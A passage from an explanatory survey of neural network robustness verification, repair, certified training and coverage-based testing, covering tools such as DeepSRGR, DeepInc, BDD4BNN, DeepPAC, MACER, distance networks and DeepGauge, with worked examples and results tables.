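The same method can prove a weaker property, that at least a stated share of the inputs in a region keep their label. DeepSRGR adds up the volumes of the boxes it cannot rule out, which gives an upper limit on the share that might fail. The researchers tested this on three networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and split each region into 32 parts. In more than 75% of the cases, DeepSRGR's upper limit was less than a tenth of DeepPoly's. Such a limit is useful where strict robustness fails but failures are rare,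 and unlike an estimate from random samples, it does not depend on a confidence level.

### Tighter lines for smooth functions

Some networks use S-shaped functions, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^−z), instead of ReLU. These functions have no straight parts, so every neuron needs enclosing lines, even if its input hardly varies. There are many reasonable ways to draw these lines, and earlier researchers had proposed several definitions of the "tightest" pair.

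Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at East China Normal University showed in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* that these definitions can mislead. In their example, a small network is robust if the difference between two scores is always positive. One common rule chooses the lines that leave the least area between themselves and the curve. With those lines, the verifier could only bound the difference between −0.079 and 6.073, so it could not prove robustness. Zhang and colleagues then used lines that touch the curve at the two ends of its range. These lines are further from the curve at most points, but they gave bounds of 0.177 and 5.817, which proved robustness.

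This is the same difficulty as with the lower line in the ReLU example. The area around one neuron's curve does not reflect the weights in later layers, which determine how much each error matters and whether two errors add up or cancel.

Zhang and colleagues found similar evidence when they ran three existing tools on 20 networks and compared the average radius each could certify. VeriNet certified the largest average radius on 13 networks and DeepCert on the other seven, but the two never differed by more than 0.0004. With margins this small, the comparison is better evidence that no rule is always best than that either tool has a real advantage.

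Their alternative is "network-wise" tightness, which judges all the lines together by the radius that they certify for the whole network. Finding the best set is a hard optimisation problem, because the best line for one neuron depends on the lines for the others. The researchers solved it for two special cases:

- **Networks with one hidden layer.** A search that follows gradients adjusts the lines together.
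- **Networks with no negative weights.** A rule that treats each neuron separately is provably the best for the whole network. Such networks have uses in detecting malware and spam.

In these two cases, their tool NeWise certified radii up to 251.28% larger than its competitors did, and on convolutional networks up to 122.22% larger. The proof of tightness does not extend to networks in general, so on most networks the method remains a well-motivated heuristic.

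### Reusing a proof after the network changes

Developers often modify a network after verifying it, for example to correct an error. Verifying the new version from scratch wastes effort, especially if the weights have barely changed. The ISCAS tool DeepInc, which Liu and colleagues presented in the *Journal of Software* in 2025, tries to reuse the earlier verification. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, describes the method in detail.

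DeepInc builds on Reluplex, which splits a problem into branches by assuming that uncertain neurons are on or off. It closes a branch when it reaches an equation that cannot hold. For instance, if x = 2p − q, with p at most 2 and q at least 0, then x cannot exceed 4. If the branch also requires x to be at least 5, the equation has no solution, so the branch contains no counterexample.

For a modified network, DeepInc returns to each closed branch and computes new bounds for the quantities in the equation that closed it. If the contradiction remains, the branch stays closed; otherwise, DeepInc resumes the ordinary search from that point. If the original network had a counterexample, DeepInc looks for a new one first in the same branch, then in nearby branches that the earlier search never reached, and finally in the closed branches. The procedure remains sound and complete, apart from rounding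 errors, because it falls back on a full search wherever the old argument fails.

Yang and colleagues tested the 2023 version on five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 hidden neurons. They used four safety properties and three local robustness properties, and changed the weights at random by up to 5%. They compared DeepInc with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. DeepInc was faster in 81% of the cases, and Marabou took about twice as long in total. DeepInc was 61% faster where the property held and 4,101% faster where a counterexample existed, and it was more than 100 times faster in 11 cases. Between 86% and 89% of the closed branches stayed closed without a new search.

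These tests favoured DeepInc in that every modified network got the same verdict as the original. The experiments therefore never covered a change that broke or restored a property. Such changes matter most when someone repairs or attacks a network, and they are also where reasoning reused from the original network is most likely to fail.

In the 2025 version, Liu and colleagues also compare DeepInc with α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier. They report a clear speed-up for networks that violate the property both before and after the change. This fits the earlier pattern, in which DeepInc was best at finding a new counterexample close to an old one.

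### Repairing faulty networks

A counterexample shows that a network is wrong but not how to correct it. In an ordinary program, a developer can often trace an error to a particular line. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020), from Zhejiang University, points out that using a verification result to improve a network is much harder. An error may involve many weights, and changing them can make correct answers wrong.

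Ma, Yang and colleagues (2024) use bound propagation in *VeRe* to decide which neurons to change. They note that earlier methods for finding the responsible neurons depended heavily on good examples of the error. VeRe instead uses linear relaxation, the same kind of enclosing lines as in verification, to calculate each neuron's "repair significance", then adjusts the parameters of the most significant neurons. The team came from Hangzhou Dianzi University, Zhejiang University, ISCAS and its Nanjing institute, and the University of Manchester. Three members, Pengfei Yang, Jingyi Wang and Cheng-Chao Huang, had also worked on DeepSRGR.

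The researchers tested VeRe on two kinds of fault, backdoors and violations of safety properties. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a network give the answer an attacker wants. On average, VeRe cut the success rate of backdoor attacks from 98.47% to 0.38%, while the networks' normal performance fell by 0.9%. VeRe also repaired all 36 violations of safety properties, with an average generalisation score of 99.87%. This score measures how well a repair carries over to inputs that weren't used to make it.

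The backdoor result is strong evidence that the repairs work, but an attack success rate is measured only on test inputs, so it does not prove that a backdoor is gone. DeepInc's developers were more cautious with safety properties. They adapted an existing repair method to limit how much each weight could change, so that other properties would probably still hold, and then used DeepInc to verify that the original fault was gone.

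Several later papers continue this work. In *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Chi, Ma and colleagues at ISCAS, Hangzhou, Zhejiang and Liverpool construct patches to repair a network so that it satisfies a stated property. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) seek provable repairs for backdoors, adversarial attacks and violations of safety properties. They present the work as a response to the arms race between attackers and defenders. A preimage is the set of inputs that lead to a given set of outputs, so the analysis works from outputs back to inputs, the reverse of ordinary bound propagation. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Wang and colleagues apply provable repair to fairness. These last two papers come entirely from institutions in Hangzhou, so this line of research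 no longer depends on ISCAS.

### Cost, rounding and small neighbourhoods

Computing time and memory remain serious obstacles. In *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Guo, Wan and colleagues name limited scalability as one of the main problems in the field, as do Zhu, Wang and colleagues in *Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*. In the 2019 experiments, symbolic propagation with boxes handled the 89,572-neuron network but took about 29 hours for a single picture. The versions with zonotopes ran out of memory.

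Greater precision takes more computation. In each round, DeepSRGR solves two linear programs for every input and every uncertain neuron, one for the lower limit and one for the upper. For one image, the 9 × 200 network had 913 uncertain neurons. Counting the 784 input pixels, DeepSRGR had to solve about 3,400 linear programs for each wrong class in the first round. The researchers used a server with 512 gigabytes of memory and ran up to 96 processes at once. Language models are much larger, with billions of weights.

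Rounding errors can make a verifier unsound. Most linear programming solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a limited number of digits. Yang and colleagues explain in their 2019 paper that such a solver may report that a set of conditions has no solution when it has one. In verification, "no solution" means "no counterexample", so a rounding error can produce a false proof.

In the researchers' own experiments, Reluplex gave contradictory answers to one of the 25 questions about ACAS Xu, probably because of floating-point error, as they suggested. It reported an adversarial example after 1,236 seconds, but when given the tighter limits, it reported after 442 seconds that there was none. Running the network on the reported example would be a simple way to check the first answer.

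DeepSRGR has the same weakness. Its developers ignored floating-point error because linear programming with reliable rounding was too slow for their experiments. The results are still useful, since most margins are probably much larger than the rounding errors, but the omission matters to anyone who wants to use a proof as evidence that a product is safe.

Even a correct proof covers only the inputs in its specification. At a radius of 0.015, each pixel can change by up to 1.5% of the range from black to white. DeepSRGR proved robustness at this radius for 36 of the 50 images on the 9 × 200 network. Those proofs do not cover another image, or the same digit after a small rotation that changes some pixels by more than 1.5%. Enlarging the region makes more neurons uncertain, which loosens the limits and requires more computation.

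The ACAS Xu networks are a partial exception. They have only five inputs, which describe the speeds and relative positions of two aircraft. Because these inputs have a physical meaning, engineers can write requirements for whole classes of encounters, such as those with a distant and much slower aircraft. Individual pixels have no such meaning, so researchers usually verify image classifiers only within small neighbourhoods around chosen pictures.

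## Guarantees by exact encoding, by sampling and by network design

Bound propagation often fails to prove properties that are true, and researchers in mainland China have tried several ways to address this. Teams at NUDT and ShanghaiTech University encoded small networks exactly. ISCAS researchers drew random samples and accepted a small, stated chance of error. Researchers at Peking University used random noise to certify large networks, then designed a new type of network whose robustness is easy to prove.

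### Exact answers for small ReLU networks

In model checking, engineers write a requirement as a logical formula, and a program decides whether a model of the system satisfies it. In a 2020 paper, Liu and colleagues applied model checking to neural networks, using the trained network as the model. Their logic has a symbol for "one layer later", so a formula can relate an input to the network's final scores. In this logic, a network with one hidden layer and two classes is locally robust at x if, for every input within distance ε of x, the right class's score two layers later is at least as high as the other's.

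The checker removes ReLU by going through the on-off combinations of the neurons, and the number of combinations doubles with each added neuron. For each combination, it solves a linear system that also requires the input to be zero or more for every "on" neuron and zero or less for every "off" neuron.

One of the test networks is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, five hidden neurons and two scores, and all its weights are whole numbers. At the input (0, 0), three neurons are on, with values 4, 6 and 1, and the first score leads the second by −26 to −28. While no neuron changes state, the lead is

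2 − 90x₁ + 3x₂.

If each input can change by up to ε, the lead can shrink to 2 − 93ε, which reaches zero at ε = 2/93, or about 0.0215. No neuron changes state within that distance, so this is the exact radius. Consistent with this, the checker proved robustness at ε = 0.01 and found a counterexample at ε = 0.025, taking about a second each time.

Liu and colleagues also measured how the checker's running time grows with the number of hidden neurons. They used a formula meant to express that the network's first output is bounded: for every input between 0 and 1, there exists a number c that the output does not exceed. As written, c can differ for each input, so the formula is true of every network, but the timings are still informative. The checker needed 1 second for three hidden neurons, 46 seconds for five and 26 minutes for seven. With eight, it exceeded the one-hour limit.

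The researchers aimed to check kinds of formula that existing tools could not express, rather than to compete with other verifiers on speed. They proved that memory exponential in the number of hidden neurons is enough for the class they studied.

Integer programming, which Liu and colleagues mention as an alternative, is another exact way to handle these combinations. It gives each neuron a variable d that must be 0 or 1. If z is the neuron's input, a its output and M a number larger than z can ever be in either direction, four conditions reproduce ReLU:

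a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ Md, a ≤ z + M(1 − d).

The constraints force a = z when d = 1 and a = 0 when d = 0. A solver can often rule out many combinations of the d variables at once.

### Counting adversarial examples in binarised networks

Quantised networks store each number with only a few bits so that they can run on small devices. In binarised networks, the extreme case, nearly all weights and neuron values are either +1 or −1. Quantisation can change a network's behaviour, so a proof about the original network may not hold for the quantised one.

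*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) presented a tool that verifies binarised networks exactly. The tool can determine whether a region contains adversarial examples and count them. The team came from ShanghaiTech University and the University of Surrey, and included Fu Song, who had also worked on the model-checking paper.

The method works because a binarised neuron's output depends only on how many inputs match the signs of their weights. Take a neuron with three inputs, each +1 or −1, and weights +1, +1 and −1, which outputs +1 if the weighted sum is at least zero. Each match adds 1 to the sum, and each mismatch subtracts 1. With k matches the sum is k − (3 − k) = 2k − 3, so the neuron outputs +1 when at least two inputs match, which happens for four of the eight possible input combinations. A constant term or the usual normalisation step changes only the number of matches required.

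BDD4BNN stores these conditions as binary decision diagrams, which resemble flow charts. Each node tests one bit and has one exit for each value, and different routes can share later nodes. The diagram for "at least two of three" needs four nodes. For "at least 50 of 100" it needs 2,550, although 100 bits have more than 10³⁰ combinations. The tool combines the diagrams layer by layer until it has one for each class, containing exactly the inputs that the network assigns to that class. Building the diagrams takes most of the time, and counting their inputs is then quick.

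In these experiments, distance is the number of pixels flipped between black and white. An image of 100 pixels has 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 versions with at most two flipped pixels, including the original. The table gives the average results for ten handwritten digits on a network with 70 hidden neurons.

| Flipped pixels allowed | Versions of each image | Misclassified versions | Share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
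| 2 | 5,051 | 2,261 | 44.76% | 0.14 seconds |
| 3 | 166,751 | 64,372 | 38.60% | 1.96 seconds |
| 4 | 4,087,976 | 1,829,103 | 44.74% | 45 seconds |

The shares are high partly because the network was inaccurate. It classified only 71.1% of the test images correctly, and it misclassified six of these ten images before any pixel changed.

Exact counts can also be used to check statistical tools such as NPAQ, an earlier tool that estimates the number of adversarial examples. With the settings in this comparison, NPAQ's estimate should be within a factor of 1.8 of the true number at least 80% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that it was in 89 of 115 cases, or 77%. They count this as a shortfall, but it is only three cases short of 80%, which could easily be due to chance. BDD4BNN was between 5 and 1,340 times faster than NPAQ.

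The largest networks had 200 hidden neurons, and the most accurate classified 88.23% of test images correctly. BDD4BNN finished every case with up to four flipped pixels, but only 48 of 80 cases with six. Layer width mattered more than image size. With six flipped pixels, the tool failed on all ten images for a network with 100 inputs and one layer of 100 neurons, but took about four minutes per image for a network with 784 inputs and at most 50 neurons per layer. Covering every possible input was much harder. A network with 36 inputs took three hours and about 153 million nodes, and one with 64 inputs exceeded the eight-hour limit.

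In 2021, diagrams of this kind were not yet available for quantised networks with several bits per number. Zhang and colleagues report that researchers encoded such networks for SMT solvers instead. Integer programming also suits these networks, because their stored values are effectively whole numbers.

### DeepPAC: fitting a simple model to samples

The networks that people actually use are far larger. ResNet50, a standard image classifier, has almost 37 million hidden neurons by the count of Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*. The team, from ISCAS, its Nanjing institute and Queen's University Belfast, developed a tool called DeepPAC that only needs to run the network and read its scores. For a given image and radius, it works as follows:

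1. It draws random inputs from the region and records how far each wrong class's score is above or below the right one's.
2. It fits a linear function to these differences, choosing the coefficients that make the largest error, λ, as small as possible.
3. It adds λ to the function and finds the maximum over the region, which is easy because a linear function is largest at a corner of a box. If the maximum is below zero for every wrong class, the network passes.

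The result is a PAC guarantee, short for "probably approximately correct". "Approximately" means that the linear function may be off by more than λ on a small share p of the inputs. "Probably" means that the statement holds with confidence 1 − η, because the samples might be unrepresentative. A theorem from control engineering gives a sufficient number of samples, K, when there are d unknowns to fit:

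K ≥ (2/p)(ln(1/η) + d).

The paper gives an example with two inputs, each between −1 and 1. The linear function's three coefficients and λ make four unknowns. For an error rate of 1% and a confidence of 99.9%, the formula gives 200 × (6.908 + 4), so DeepPAC needs 2,182 samples. The fitted function is −22.405 + 2.800x₁ − 9.095x₂, with λ = 9.821. Its maximum is −10.510, at the corner (1, −1). Adding λ gives −0.689, which is below zero, so the network passes.

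The same formula shows which requirements are expensive:

| Unknowns | Error rate | Confidence | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1% | 99.9% | 2,182 |
| 4 | 1% | 99.9999% | 3,564 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 21,816 |
| 51 | 1% | 99.9% | 11,582 |
| 7,066 | 1% | 99.9% | 1,414,582 |

Higher confidence requires few extra samples because the number needed depends on confidence only through a logarithm. An error rate ten times lower needs ten times as many samples, and each further coefficient adds 200 samples at an error rate of 1%. The last row shows how many samples MNIST would need if DeepPAC fitted all the coefficients at once, with 785 for each of nine wrong classes, plus λ. The researchers tried this with an error rate of 40%, which needs far fewer samples, and still ran out of memory at 10 gigabytes.

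DeepPAC therefore handles each wrong class separately. It makes a rough fit to a first batch of samples to find the most important coefficients, then refines only those with fresh samples. For ImageNet photographs, it first gives all the pixels in each 7-by-7 square the same coefficients, then repeatedly splits the most influential quarter of the squares into smaller ones.

Li and colleagues compared DeepPAC with three other tools on 12 MNIST networks. ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich, computed a radius that was certainly safe. PGD, a standard attack, searched step by step for adversarial examples, which set an upper limit on the safe radius. PROVERO, another statistical tool, estimated the radius directly from samples. Most of DeepPAC's estimates fell between the ERAN and PGD values. PROVERO's estimates often exceeded 100 of the 255 brightness levels, well beyond distances at which PGD had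 found adversarial examples.

PROVERO's results may still be correct, because they allow 1% of random inputs to fail. BDD4BNN's exact counts show how much such an allowance can matter. On one binarised network, an image of a zero was completely safe only up to one flipped pixel. When Zhang and colleagues allowed 3% of the altered images to fail, the limit rose to four pixels.

DeepPAC's guarantee permits the same 1% of failures, but it is stricter in practice because the linear function must also stay below zero at the corners of the region, where every pixel has changed by the full amount. Random samples rarely land near a corner, but attackers often look there. The samples do not prove that the linear function is accurate at the corners, so DeepPAC's radius is a better estimate but not a proof against attack.

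The method scaled to large networks. Li and colleagues tested two ResNet50 networks on 50 ImageNet photographs each, allowing a change of 4 brightness levels. When the photographs came from ten classes, 30 passed on one network and 29 on the other. With all 1,000 classes, only 10 and 6 passed. Each check used 121,600 samples and took less than half an hour on a desktop computer. In the ten-class test, PGD found only one adversarial example for each network, so about 20 photographs per network neither passed nor had a known failure.

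DeepPAC also works on systems whose internals are secret. The researchers tested Baidu's public image-recognition service on a photograph of a dandelion, with a radius of 5 brightness levels. The photograph did not pass, and the corner where the linear function peaked was a real adversarial example that changed Baidu's top answer from "dandelion" to "sky".

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also relies on samples, but it protects against every change within its radius, including one an attacker has chosen. It turns the original classifier into a smoothed one, which adds random noise to the input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The noise is normally distributed, with the same standard deviation, σ, for every pixel.

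Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, build on a 2019 theorem by Cohen and colleagues that gives the certified radius. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading answer, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The prediction cannot change within

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. It maps 0.5 to 0, 0.9 to about 1.28 and 0.1 to about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

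The formula follows from the worst case. If an attacker moves the input by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and most of the new cloud still overlaps the old one. The leading answer's position on the normal curve can therefore fall, and the runner-up's rise, by at most r/σ each. In the example, r = 0.64 can move each position by 1.28, to 0. Each answer then has a probability of one half, and the prediction could change.

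Distance here is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With values on a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 allows a single value to change by 0.64 if the others stay fixed. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 values, and if they all change equally, each can change by only 0.64/√3072, or about 3 brightness levels out of 255.

The method estimates pA and pB from samples, so the radius holds only with a stated confidence. No finite number of samples can show that pA is exactly 1, which limits the radius that a given noise level can certify. More noise raises the limit but makes the images harder to recognise.

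### MACER: training for a larger radius

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and that a method proves robust at a stated distance. Zhai and colleagues, from Peking University, Carnegie Mellon University, UCLA and Google, tried to raise it by including the certified radius in the training objective. Their method, MACER, adds a second penalty to the usual one for wrong answers. The second penalty applies to images that the smoothed classifier already gets right, and grows as their certified radius falls below a target. Enlarging a radius beyond the target does not reduce the penalty further, and this limit also prevents the calculation from becoming unstable when pA is close to 1.

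Training adjusts weights in small steps, so it needs a radius that changes smoothly with the weights, but a count of votes changes only in whole numbers. MACER instead averages the probabilities that the network assigns to each class, and Zhai and colleagues prove that the same radius formula holds for a classifier built on these averages.

They compared MACER with two other ways to train smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. The results below are for σ = 0.25. Accuracy at radius 0 is ordinary accuracy on unaltered images.

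| Training method | Accuracy at radius 0 | At radius 0.5 | At radius 0.75 | Average radius | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 75% | 43% | 26% | 0.416 | 1.3 hours |
| Adversarial training | 74% | 57% | 47% | 0.538 | 82.9 hours |
| MACER | 81% | 59% | 43% | 0.556 | 61.6 hours |

MACER had the best average radius and ordinary accuracy, but adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples, did better at the largest radius in the table. None of the three methods certified any images at a radius of 1 with this much noise. With σ = 1, MACER certified 32% of images at that radius, but its ordinary accuracy fell to 45%.

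On ImageNet, MACER took 118 hours to train, compared with 193 for adversarial training, and its average radius was again slightly larger. Zhai and colleagues present this saving as a main advantage. However, MACER needs more computation than training on noisy images alone. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), which uses robustness certificates to construct attacks, estimates that MACER can increase the average radius by 10–20% but increases the computation needed for training more than tenfold. In the original CIFAR-10 experiment, the average radius rose by 34% and each pass through the training data took 16 times as long. On ImageNet, the radius rose by 16% and each pass took only 1.6 times as long.

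### Networks built from distances

At Peking University, Liwei Wang's group, which had worked on MACER, then changed the network itself. An ordinary neuron can amplify a small change. If it adds up 1,000 inputs with a weight of 1 and each input grows by 0.01, the sum grows by 10. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, replaced the weighted sum with a distance:

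u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b.

The symbol ‖·‖∞ means the largest difference in any coordinate. For x = (0.2, 0.9) and w = (0.5, 0.4), the differences are 0.3 and 0.5, so the neuron's output is 0.5 + b. The network learns w and b during training.

Such a neuron cannot amplify a change. Suppose that x becomes x′. By the triangle inequality, the distance from x′ to w is at most the distance from x′ to x plus the distance from x to w. Subtracting the old output from the new one gives

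u(x′) − u(x) ≤ ‖x′ − x‖∞.

Swapping x and x′ gives the same bound in the other direction, so the output never changes by more than the input does. Such a function is 1-Lipschitz. Since this holds for every neuron in a layer, the largest change in the layer's output is no greater than the largest change in its input. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the bound holds for the whole network.

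Suppose the leading class is ahead of the runner-up by a margin m, and every input value changes by at most δ. The leading score can fall by at most δ and any other score can rise by at most δ, so the lead shrinks by at most 2δ. The answer therefore cannot change while δ is less than m/2, which is the certified radius. If the top two scores are −1.20 and −1.35, for example, the margin is 0.15 and the certified radius is 0.075. Certification takes a single run of the network, with no linear programs or sampling.

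The main difficulty is training. A distance neuron's output depends only on the coordinate with the largest difference, so each training step gives information about very few weights. In early attempts, less than 1% of the weights changed during a full pass through the data. Zhang, Cai and colleagues therefore began with a smoother measure of distance, to which every coordinate contributes, and gradually moved towards the exact one.

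Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, found that this solution had caused a new problem, because the smoother neurons are not 1-Lipschitz and their amplification multiplies from layer to layer. In the six-layer network from the first paper, it could reach several hundredfold at the start of training. A margin is then a poor measure of robustness, and at the end of training only 1.62% of the training images had reached the target margin. The researchers changed the objective so that training first focuses on separating the classes, then shifts towards robustness as the neurons approach their exact form.

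### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The standard test on CIFAR-10 lets every value change by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. The first distance-network paper compares its results with those of networks trained to make bound propagation succeed:

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with interval bounds | 50.99% | 31.27% | 29.19% |
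| Trained with interval and linear bounds | 46.29% | 35.69% | 33.38% |
| Distance network | 56.80% | 37.46% | 33.30% |
| Distance network with two ordinary layers on top | 50.80% | 37.06% | 35.42% |

The pure distance network matched the best earlier certified accuracy and was much more accurate on unaltered images. Adding ordinary layers raised certified accuracy by about two percentage points, but those layers again required bound propagation. Eight months later, the new training objective raised the pure distance network's certified accuracy from 33.30% to 40.06% without changing the architecture.

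Certified accuracy was much lower on harder data. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the first paper reached 16.31%, even though each value could change by only one brightness level.

In theory, distance networks can do much better. Zhang, Cai and colleagues prove that these networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region as closely as desired, using layers only two neurons wider than the input. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues prove that if any two images from different classes are more than 2r apart, a two-layer distance network can classify every image correctly and certify each one at radius r.

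The network built in the proof stores each image in its own neuron and returns the class of the nearest stored image. A stored image is at distance 0 from its own class and more than 2r from any other, so the margin is more than 2r and the certified radius is at least r. For CIFAR-10, r is about 0.106, more than three times the 8/255 used in the standard test. By contrast, interval bounds on ordinary networks cannot achieve perfect certified accuracy even for one simple set of three points, according to a proof the paper cites.

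The theorem shows that distance networks can represent a classifier with higher certified accuracy on the training data, so limited expressive power does not explain their low accuracy there. The network in the proof memorises its examples, so the theorem does not explain how to classify new images. Training and generalisation are the more likely obstacles to higher certified accuracy.

The group's *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) examines which networks have this ability. Many earlier 1-Lipschitz networks use ordinary weighted sums but restrict the weights. The paper proves that the standard versions of these networks cannot achieve good certified robustness on some datasets of discrete points, or approximate some 1-Lipschitz functions. But two-layer distance networks can represent any function from true-or-false inputs to a true-or-false output.

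The explanation involves the ability to pick out the largest value in a list, the second largest, and so on. SortNet, the network the paper proposes, has this ability and includes distance networks as a special case. It achieved higher certified accuracy than earlier 1-Lipschitz networks on several datasets, and training it took a similar amount of computation to training an ordinary network.

The 40.06% result was a record in October 2021. It should not be taken as the best certified accuracy in 2025 or 2026.

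### What each guarantee covers

All of these methods can lead to the claim that a network is "robust" at an image, but the claim means something different for each method.

| Method | Networks it can handle | What it guarantees | Role of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD4BNN | Binarised, up to about 200 hidden neurons in the experiments | The exact number of adversarial examples in the region | None |
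| DeepPAC | Any that one can run and whose scores one can read | At most a stated share of random inputs in the region fail | Some inputs may fail, and the samples may mislead |
| Randomised smoothing | Any that one can run many times | No change within the Euclidean radius alters the smoothed answer | The samples may mislead |
| Distance network | Only those built from distance neurons | No change of less than half the margin alters the answer | None |

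Even if DeepPAC's samples are representative, up to 1% of the inputs in the region may be adversarial examples, and an attacker needs only one. Randomised smoothing guarantees that there are none within the radius if its samples are representative. DeepPAC's guarantee is therefore better suited to random disturbances, such as sensor noise, than to attacks, provided the disturbances resemble the uniform distribution from which it draws its samples.

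Rare failures do occur. On the network in BDD4BNN's table, an image of a zero had no adversarial examples with up to two flipped pixels. With three flipped pixels, the exact count found some, but so few that they are hard to see in the researchers' chart.

Certified accuracies can also be compared only after converting the distances. A change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. With σ = 1, MACER certified 22% of test images at a radius of 1.75, so its guarantee covers the standard test for at least 22% of images. This is well below the distance networks' 33% to 40%, but MACER was not designed for this test. Its guarantee also covers changes that the distance networks' figures do not, such as a large change to a single pixel.

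The guarantee may not apply to the network a developer already has. BDD4BNN and DeepPAC analyse an existing network without changing it. A smoothing certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the developer has to deploy that version, which runs the network many times for each answer. A distance network needs only one run, but the developer has to train it from scratch.

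## Testing by coverage, mutation and fuzzing

Testing proves nothing about untested inputs, so its value depends on the choice of tests. For ordinary programs, software engineers measure how much of the code their tests run (coverage), add faults on purpose to see whether the tests detect them (mutation testing), and generate new tests automatically (fuzzing). Researchers applied all three methods to neural networks in 2017 and 2018, and Ma Lei at Harbin worked on early versions of each. By 2019, other researchers in mainland China were questioning whether coverage means the same for a network as for a program.

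### Neuron coverage

The simplest measure of how thoroughly a program has been tested is statement coverage, the share of its instructions that the tests run. An instruction that the tests never run could contain any fault, so low coverage is a clear warning. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites a European standard for space software that requires 100% statement coverage at two levels of criticality.

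Statement coverage is almost useless for a neural network because nearly every input runs the same multiplications and additions. The neurons' values do vary between inputs, so DeepXplore, a 2017 tool, counts a neuron as covered if any test pushes its output above a chosen threshold. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons covered.

DeepXplore first rescales each layer's outputs for each input, so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1. If three neurons in a layer output 1, 2 and 5, rescaling turns these into 0, 0.25 and 1, and with a threshold of 0.2 the last two neurons count as covered. Outputs of 10, 20 and 50 give the same result, although they are ten times as large.

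Ma and colleagues criticised this loss of information. They also objected to using one threshold for all neurons, because some neurons always have small outputs and others always have large ones. When they tried four thresholds on networks for MNIST and ImageNet, neuron coverage was almost the same for ordinary test images and adversarial examples.

### DeepGauge's finer criteria

DeepGauge uses the training data to establish what is normal for each neuron. It runs the training images through the network and records the lowest and highest output of every neuron. Five criteria then describe what a set of tests adds:

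- **k-multisection neuron coverage** divides each neuron's normal range into k equal sections and gives the share of sections that the tests reach.
- **Neuron boundary coverage** looks outside the normal range. Each neuron has two "corner" regions, one below its range and one above, and the criterion gives the share of these that the tests reach.
- **Strong neuron activation coverage** counts only the upper corners.
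- **Top-k neuron coverage** gives the share of neurons that were among the k most active in their layer for at least one test.
- **Top-k neuron patterns** counts the different combinations of most active neurons across all layers.

If a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 10 in training, that range can be divided into five sections of width 2. Suppose three test inputs produce outputs of 1, 1.5 and 9. The first two outputs fall into the lowest section and the third into the highest, so the tests cover two of the five sections, or 40%. Under plain neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.5 (leaving out the rescaling), any one of these tests would cover the neuron.

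A fourth test that produces an output of 12 covers no new section, but it reaches the upper corner. Boundary coverage for this neuron rises from 0 to 50%, and strong activation coverage from 0 to 100%. If the neuron uses ReLU, its output can't be negative, so no test can reach the lower corner and boundary coverage can't exceed 50%. Ma and colleagues suggest that ReLU is why strong activation coverage was higher than boundary coverage in most of their experiments.

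The team worked at the Harbin Institute of Technology, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, Kyushu University in Japan, Monash University in Australia, and Carnegie Mellon and the University of Illinois in the United States. They tested three small MNIST networks with 52 to 268 neurons and two ImageNet networks, VGG-19 with about 16,000 neurons and ResNet-50 with about 94,000. For each network, they measured the coverage of ordinary test images, then added an equal number of adversarial examples from one attack at a time. The table shows the results for ResNet-50. FGSM changes the image in one step, BIM takes several smaller steps, and C&W searches for a very small change that still makes the network misclassify the image.

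| Criterion | 5,000 photographs | With FGSM | With BIM | With C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000-multisection coverage | 22.8% | 29.3% | 29.6% | 29.4% |
| Boundary coverage | 4.1% | 6.9% | 11.5% | 4.7% |
| Strong activation coverage | 4.7% | 7.0% | 13.1% | 5.4% |
| Top-1 neuron coverage | 26.8% | 30.3% | 29.1% | 29.5% |
| Top-1 neuron patterns | 4,999 | 9,998 | 9,998 | 9,948 |

Ma and colleagues took the increases as evidence that raising coverage improves the chance of finding defects, though it does not guarantee finding new ones. The comparison is weaker than it looks because adding adversarial examples doubled the number of tests, and none of these figures can fall when tests are added. The researchers did not compare this with adding 5,000 more ordinary photographs. The problem is clearest in the pattern count, which mainly reflects the number of images because almost every photograph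 has its own pattern.

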